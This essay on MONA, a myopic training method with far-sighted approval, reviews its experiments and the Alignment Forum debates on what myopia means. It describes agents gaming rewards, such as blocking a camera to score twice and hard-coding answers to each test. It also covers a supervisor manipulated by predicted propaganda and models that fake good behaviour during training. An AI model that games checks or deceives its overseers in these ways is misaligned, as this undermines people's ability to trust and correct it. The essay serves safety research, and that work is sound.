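The approval in these tests assumed a frozen continuation policy, as the failed version of the loan experiment did. It worked here because the frozen policy never pushes a second box into the hole, even when the camera is blocked, so blocking the camera did not raise the score. In the loan task, the agent's steps could lead the frozen policy to complete the exploit. Whether a frozen policy is safe therefore depends on what it would do after the steps the agent might take.

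In a version of the grid task with no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, but it cheated less than with very noisy approval. When blocking the camera required two or three boxes instead of one, longer horizons remained safe. The researchers also started MONA training from a neural network that always blocked the camera, and the network learned the intended behaviour instead. MONA therefore changed what training rewarded and did not merely keep the agent from discovering the exploit.

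A horizon of a few steps is a compromise between MONA and ordinary training. Training counts rewards inside the window in full and doesn't directly count later ones. This separates steps less cleanly than a single-step horizon does, because later rewards still shape the agent's later actions, and those actions affect the rewards inside the earlier window. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be less dangerous than optimising the whole task, but say its effects are hard to predict.

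Developers must also decide how much work counts as one step. In the MONA paper, a step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could take into account. A single message is a natural choice for a chatbot, but a research agent might produce a whole plan before anyone responds, and that plan can contain an entire exploit.

Farquhar and colleagues advise using the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, as long as it is safely smaller than a step in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. Lindner adds that the agent should not be able, within one step, to set up a plan from which people couldn't recover. He suggests, for example, evaluating an agent's approach after an hour instead of its final result after a day. For systems far more capable than people, the safe step might be very short.

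Small steps do not prevent cheating within a step. In the coding task, agents sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. A penalty for long programs discouraged this. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such cheating is usually easier to detect and correct than a scheme spread over several steps. They describe this as a practical argument, not a guarantee.

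### A small test with learned approval

The exact approval in the grid task came from a policy that already had the intended solution. A real overseer would have to estimate that approval. Heath (2026) tried several approximate scorers on the same task in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. Heath is an independent researcher, and the work has not been peer reviewed.

| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Intended behaviour |
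|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with Heath's best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that MONA's developers released, so they confirm what the original runs recorded but don't repeat those runs. The third row comes from Heath's own experiment. Heath trained one classifier to predict the chance of intended behaviour and another to predict the chance of cheating, and used the difference between the two predictions as the approval.

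The zero in the third row is weak evidence of safety, because the agent seldom did anything useful. Blocking the camera and scoring twice takes more skill than pushing in one box, so an agent that mostly fails at the easier task is unlikely to manage the harder one. Heath's best run used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. A fair control would be ordinary training for the same 1,536 steps. If that produced no cheating either, the short training would be enough to explain the result.

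Heath ran most configurations only once, and the classifiers were simple. Longer training might teach the agent the task or lead it to exploit errors in the classifiers. Heath points out that the learned approval may have been too weak a signal to train any coherent behaviour.

Training a classifier to predict cheating also requires labeled examples of cheating, whereas MONA is meant to protect against exploits that the overseer cannot detect. Heath did not test approval based on rollouts either, so the experiment is not evidence for or against the finding about the frozen decision-maker.

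### What carries over to output selection

All these experiments trained a model, whereas output selection leaves the generator unchanged. If the generator almost never writes a summary that conveys nationality in a form the decision-maker can use, selection will rarely find one. The summary writer and the decision-maker also cannot develop a shared code, because neither learns. Selection can therefore gain from the later step only by exploiting the decision-maker's existing behaviour.

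But this may be limited protection in a task like the loan decision. Take an applicant whose cash flow points to the wrong decision, and suppose that one in ten of the generator's ordinary summaries happens to lead the decision-maker to the recorded decision. If a system draws 16 summaries, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. A scorer that has seen the application, and has learned that nationality predicts the recorded decision, can predict that decision and will pick a summary that leads to it. The decisions would then depend on nationality even though no model had learned to pass it on, because the choice among the 16 summaries would carry the information. A rater that only checks each summary for references to nationality would not favor that summary.

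## The dispute over whether this still counts as myopia

Farquhar and colleagues call their training method, MONA, myopic, although the approval it uses takes long-run consequences into account. Researchers had debated this combination on the Alignment Forum five years earlier. In a 2020 essay against myopic training, Richard Ngo claimed that one-step training on far-sighted approval gives up a lot of capability for no clear gain in safety. Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, defended this kind of training in the comments. Alex Turner, Abram Demski and Evan Hubinger also joined the discussion.

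### Two meanings of the word

Ngo defines a myopic agent as one trained to maximise only the reward for its next step. For such an agent to do anything useful over many steps, that reward must already include an estimate of how much each action will help later. He writes this reward as M(s, a), the supervisor's approval of action a in state s.

Shah suggested that the supervisor could watch the whole course of events and then approve or disapprove each action separately. Ngo answered that whether this is myopic depends on what one takes the core idea of myopia to be. The core idea could be that nobody judges an action by its effects, or that the agent does no credit assignment of its own, meaning it never has to work out which earlier action earned a later reward. Training with a scorer that predicts consequences is myopic only in the second sense, because the scorer rates actions by their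 effects but gives the agent one finished number per action, and the agent passes nothing back from later steps.

"Effects" is also ambiguous. It can mean what the supervisor expects to happen or what actually happened. MONA's rule falls between these readings because it lets the supervisor predict effects but not observe them.

| How an action gets its score | Ignores all effects | Ignores observed effects | Agent assigns no credit |
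|---|---|---|---|
| Local quality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forecast of consequences | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supervisor watches the whole task, then scores each action | No | No | Yes |
| Ordinary training passes later rewards back | No | No | No |

Ngo calls watching first and scoring afterwards "semi-myopia", and he sees its appeal. When an agent sends an email, an ordinary trainer can give no reward at first and assign one when the reply arrives, whereas a strictly myopic supervisor has to judge the email at once. But suppose that a series of actions misleads the supervisor into thinking that the final state is excellent. Having seen that state, the supervisor will approve every action that led to it, which does the agent's credit assignment for it. Training will then reinforce all those actions, just as if a large final reward had been passed back to them. Shah agreed that anyone worried about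 manipulation over N actions shouldn't let the agent take N actions before judging them.

The loan experiment supports Ngo on this point, because the forbidden information came back once a frozen model's decision supplied the score. Whether that training counts as myopic depends on how the word is defined, but the incentive returned under either definition.

### Berries, boats and propaganda

An agent that gets a reward for every berry it collects has reason to acquire tools, land and influence, because these help with almost any goal. Ngo points out that a supervisor who approves actions based on predictions that they will lead to more berries will teach the same instrumental aims, if the predictions are correct. Approval that isn't based on such predictions may be safe, but he thinks it can't train a competent agent.

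Shah replied that a supervisor who sees the agent trying to take over the world to get berries will refuse that step. He gave the example of an agent that learned to go round in circles for points in a boat-racing game, and said that a person approving each action would not have approved of the circling. Ngo objected that a person giving rewards could penalise the circling just as well if they had the same chance to notice it. Shah largely accepted this, but argued that people are better at approving actions than at specifying rewards. Ngo doubted that this holds for agents that find strategies nobody has thought of, because the supervisor then doesn't know what an action is worth until they see its results.

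Ngo also argues that prediction can expose a supervisor to manipulation. He imagines an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda for AI. To judge the opening paragraph, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the novel. The supervisor reads the propaganda in that prediction, is swayed by it and approves the paragraph. A vaguer prediction would leave the propaganda out, but it would not let the supervisor reward detailed plans, such as making the exact bolts a rocket will need months later.

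MONA's experiments don't test this dilemma. Its frozen decision-maker reacted to a real summary, while Ngo's supervisor is swayed by an imagined text. The rater that kept the loan agents honest also needed almost no foresight. A test would need a task in which the rater can tell a good first step from a bad one only by making a detailed forecast.

Shah's other reply was that the overseer can be stronger than the agent. In iterated amplification, a person judges with the help of many copies of the current model, and in debate, two models argue in front of a judge. Such an overseer need not judge by outcomes alone. Shah observed that people mostly act on habits and rules of thumb. For example, most people don't estimate the results before they reject killing one person to save five others with the organs. He conceded that an overseer weaker than the agent would probably have to focus on consequences.

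AlphaGo's developers could use a simple program that checked who had won. Ngo thinks that having to understand the merits of every move would have delayed them by years or decades. Farquhar and colleagues concede much of this point when they say that MONA would probably not learn a move like AlphaGo's move 37.

### Turning approval into reward

Ngo supports his case with a proof that approval and reward are interchangeable. Assume that each action leads to one definite next state s′. The optimal action value Q*(s, a) is the best total that the agent can still reach after taking a, and it satisfies

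Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ max Q*(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. If the supervisor's approval M equals Q*, rearranging gives the reward that matches it:

R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′).

The formula also works for an approval that nobody derived from a reward. Start with any M, define R in this way, and M satisfies the equation above by construction. With bounded approval and γ below 1, only one function can satisfy it, so M is the optimal action value for R. An ordinary agent that maximises R over the whole task then behaves like a one-step agent that maximises M. (Turner noted that this requires a reward that depends on the action. Rewards for states alone can't reproduce every M.)

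Adding up the rewards along a path shows why the two agents agree. Most terms cancel, and the discounted total comes to

max M(s₀, a) − Σ γᵗ [ max M(s_t, a) − M(s_t, a_t) ].

The agent can't change the first term. Each bracket is the approval the agent gave up at step t by not taking the most approved action. The total is therefore highest when the agent always takes the most approved action, which is the myopic rule.

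### Where mistakes make a difference

This equivalence holds even if M is full of errors, as long as someone computes R from M, errors included. It doesn't imply that a mistake in a reward does no more harm than the same mistake in an approval. In an invented example with γ = 1, an agent stands at a gate. It can go to a field and pick 10 berries, or go to a shed, where it can take 4 stored berries or jam the berry counter. Jamming the counter produces no berries, but the supervision wrongly values it at 12.

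| Training signal | Field, then pick | Shed, then jam | Choice at the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for berries, with the error | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 12 = 12 | Shed |
| Approval, supervisor does not foresee the jamming | 10 | 4 | Field |
| Reward computed from that approval | 0 + 10 = 10 | −8 + 12 = 4 | Field |
| Approval, supervisor foresees the jamming and overrates it | 10 | 12 | Shed |

With the berry reward, an error at the last step changes the agent's first step, because the agent plans its route towards the error. When the supervisor at the gate expects only the 4 stored berries, the same error has no effect unless the agent ends up in the shed for some other reason. The computed reward preserves this good behaviour, but only by subtracting 8 points for walking to the shed (4 − 12 = −8), a penalty that nobody writing a reward for berries would think of.

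Shah mainly argued that small errors in a reward can create an incentive for catastrophe, while small errors in approval seldom do. The two middle rows illustrate this. He added that the computed reward makes the agent solve the credit-assignment problem again, although the approval had already solved it. Two agents with the same optimum may therefore behave differently while learning.

Turner thought it would take a lot for "many quasi-independently predicted approval judgments" to add up to a dangerous policy. Ngo argues that these judgments aren't independent, because the supervisor asks of each action whether it leads to the goal. He measures an error by the fault in the process that produces the approvals, since one false belief can raise the approval of every step in a plan.

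Random noise in the approval did only limited harm in MONA's grid task, as Shah would expect. But random errors are independent, and Ngo's objection concerns a supervisor whose mistakes share a cause.

Ngo limits the equivalence to training that the agent cannot influence. If an agent can temporarily increase its own reward signal, ordinary training encourages it to seek out that opportunity, while one-step training mostly doesn't. He considered this unimportant in practice because an agent would be unlikely to stumble on the training code. Agents in the grid task did stumble on blocking the camera, but that is much easier than rewriting training code.

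### Demski's attempts at a definition

In 2019, Demski tried to define myopia using weights w(n, i), which measure how much the reward at step i counts in the decision at step n. In absolute myopia, w is 1 when i = n and 0 otherwise. In episodic myopia, w is 1 for all rewards in the same episode, such as one game, and 0 for the rest. An objective could then be called myopic when no single set of weights on the rewards works for all decisions, so the agent's goal may change from one step to the next.

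An agent that learns from predicted consequences is absolutely myopic by this definition. When it makes its decision at step n, it considers only the score for that step, even if that score is based on predictions about the distant future. The definition therefore uses the credit-assignment meaning of myopia and does not restrict how the score is produced.

Demski was not satisfied with absolute myopia because it allows a program to steer the world. Suppose a program publishes forecasts about a shaky bank, and predicting collapse would cause it while predicting survival would prevent it. If the program picks whichever forecast it can get most exactly right, it earns a high reward at that step, so it still counts as absolutely myopic. Demski therefore considered a wider definition, which calls an agent myopic if it passes up some changes that would raise the reward at certain steps and lower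 it at none. This definition can cover the forecaster, but it describes an agent only by what it fails to do.

In the comments, Hubinger proposed that the objective should depend only on the agent's output and ignore what the output causes. Demski replied that any goal about the world can be turned into a goal about outputs by scoring each output with its expected value under the old goal, which is the same step as going from reward to approval. Hubinger then restricted his proposal to functions that don't evaluate the output by its consequences. This would exclude every far-sighted scorer discussed so far, except perhaps one that only measures how closely an output matches someone else's.

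Demski's framework also requires that the separate decisions not bargain with each other, because short-sighted steps that cooperated perfectly would amount to one far-sighted agent. *Open Problems in Myopia* describes how cooperation can arise without bargaining. Two players face a prisoner's dilemma in which their actions may be swapped. Normally, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does. Once the players allow for the swap, though, cooperating is worth 1 against a cooperator and 0.5 against a defector, while defecting is worth 0.5 against a cooperator and −1 against a defector, so purely selfish players cooperate. Similarly, a system that can't tell which of several situations it is in may act in ways that benefit the others, even though it cares only about its own.

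By the time of Ngo's essay, Demski had come to think that surface features, such as whether training adds up several rewards, are a poor basis for the definition. He thought a useful notion of myopic training should instead support Shah's claim, so that small errors in the signal don't lead to huge errors in the outcome. An agent that uses one-step learning to copy an ordinary learner's action values would fail this test, because it inherits whatever the ordinary learner was planning. Demski admitted that he didn't know how to make the test precise, but people can run it by corrupting the score in a known way and seeing what the agent does.

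### Can a short-sighted optimiser solve a far-sighted problem?

Hubinger took the idea further the following year in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (evhub, 2021) and the discussion below it. He argued that an optimiser can be myopic and still solve problems that need distant foresight. His example is a model whose only goal is to produce the action that HCH would produce. HCH is an imagined procedure in which a person answers questions by consulting copies of the same procedure, each of which can consult further copies. The model may reason at length about the future, but only to work out what HCH would do. Hubinger concluded that it would have no incentive to deceive anyone.

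Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, replied that such an AI would have to do something drastic enough to matter, such as designing a system of molecular machines that works as intended for hours or days. He argued that this work is far-sighted even if the parts that do it are short-sighted, just as it doesn't matter that transistors have no model of the future. The commenter TekhneMakre compared this to a conservation law: if a plan brings about distant consequences that someone chose, something must have reasoned about them. Yudkowsky endorsed the comparison.

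Hubinger accepted the law but denied that it applied to his proposal. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought the disagreement was over whether a myopic solver can solve a seriously non-myopic problem, and Hubinger confirmed that he believed it can. Wentworth expected Yudkowsky to reply that the foresight had only moved into HCH, which would then be the part that is dangerous or, more realistically, not capable enough.

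The two sides mean different things by a "myopic" solver, as the searchless chess network illustrates. The network solves far-sighted problems with a one-step rule, so the claim that Hubinger rejected is false if "myopic" describes the rule. The conservation law also holds, because the network's foresight came from Stockfish's searches.

The commenter dxu asked in what sense the optimiser was still myopic if it reasoned successfully about the distant future. Hubinger answered that it is non-deceptive, "which is the only sense that we actually care about". This changes the meaning of "myopic" a third time and shifts the question to what the model imitates. dxu argued that a faithful copy of a deceptive process will deceive, and that an unfaithful copy will probably lose the planning ability that made the process worth copying. Hubinger agreed about the faithful copy and said that one should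 copy something that isn't deceptive. He wanted a model to imitate HCH because HCH itself would be far too slow to run, but he thought it likely that HCH isn't capable enough and that developers would need a stronger target.

Edouard Harris, another commenter, restated the plan using the example of a trustworthy man called Bob. A model learns to copy Bob's behaviour and then reproduces it at great speed. The copy plans for the future as much as Bob does. On this reading, myopia only guards against adding new reasons for deception during the copying. Yudkowsky objected that the copies would be imperfect, and that enough of them to do vast amounts of work would kill everyone. Hubinger agreed that a model that merely behaves like Bob would be unsafe to copy in this way. His plan needs a model whose actual goal is imitation, and he assumed that such models can be simple enough for training to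 find.

The dispute here is about how a trained model thinks rather than how it is scored. Ngo, Shah and Demski all accepted that myopic training probably won't produce myopic thinking, meaning a system that doesn't choose by long-run consequences. In the report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith argues that such training may even do the opposite. He thinks that using short episodes to teach a model to optimise for the long term makes it more likely to acquire goals that reach beyond the episode, which could motivate it to fake good behaviour during training. MONA's theorem can't exclude this, because it concerns what training rewards and not the goals a trained model acquires. The loan and grid agents offer no evidence either way, since the researchers tested them only on the tasks they had learned.
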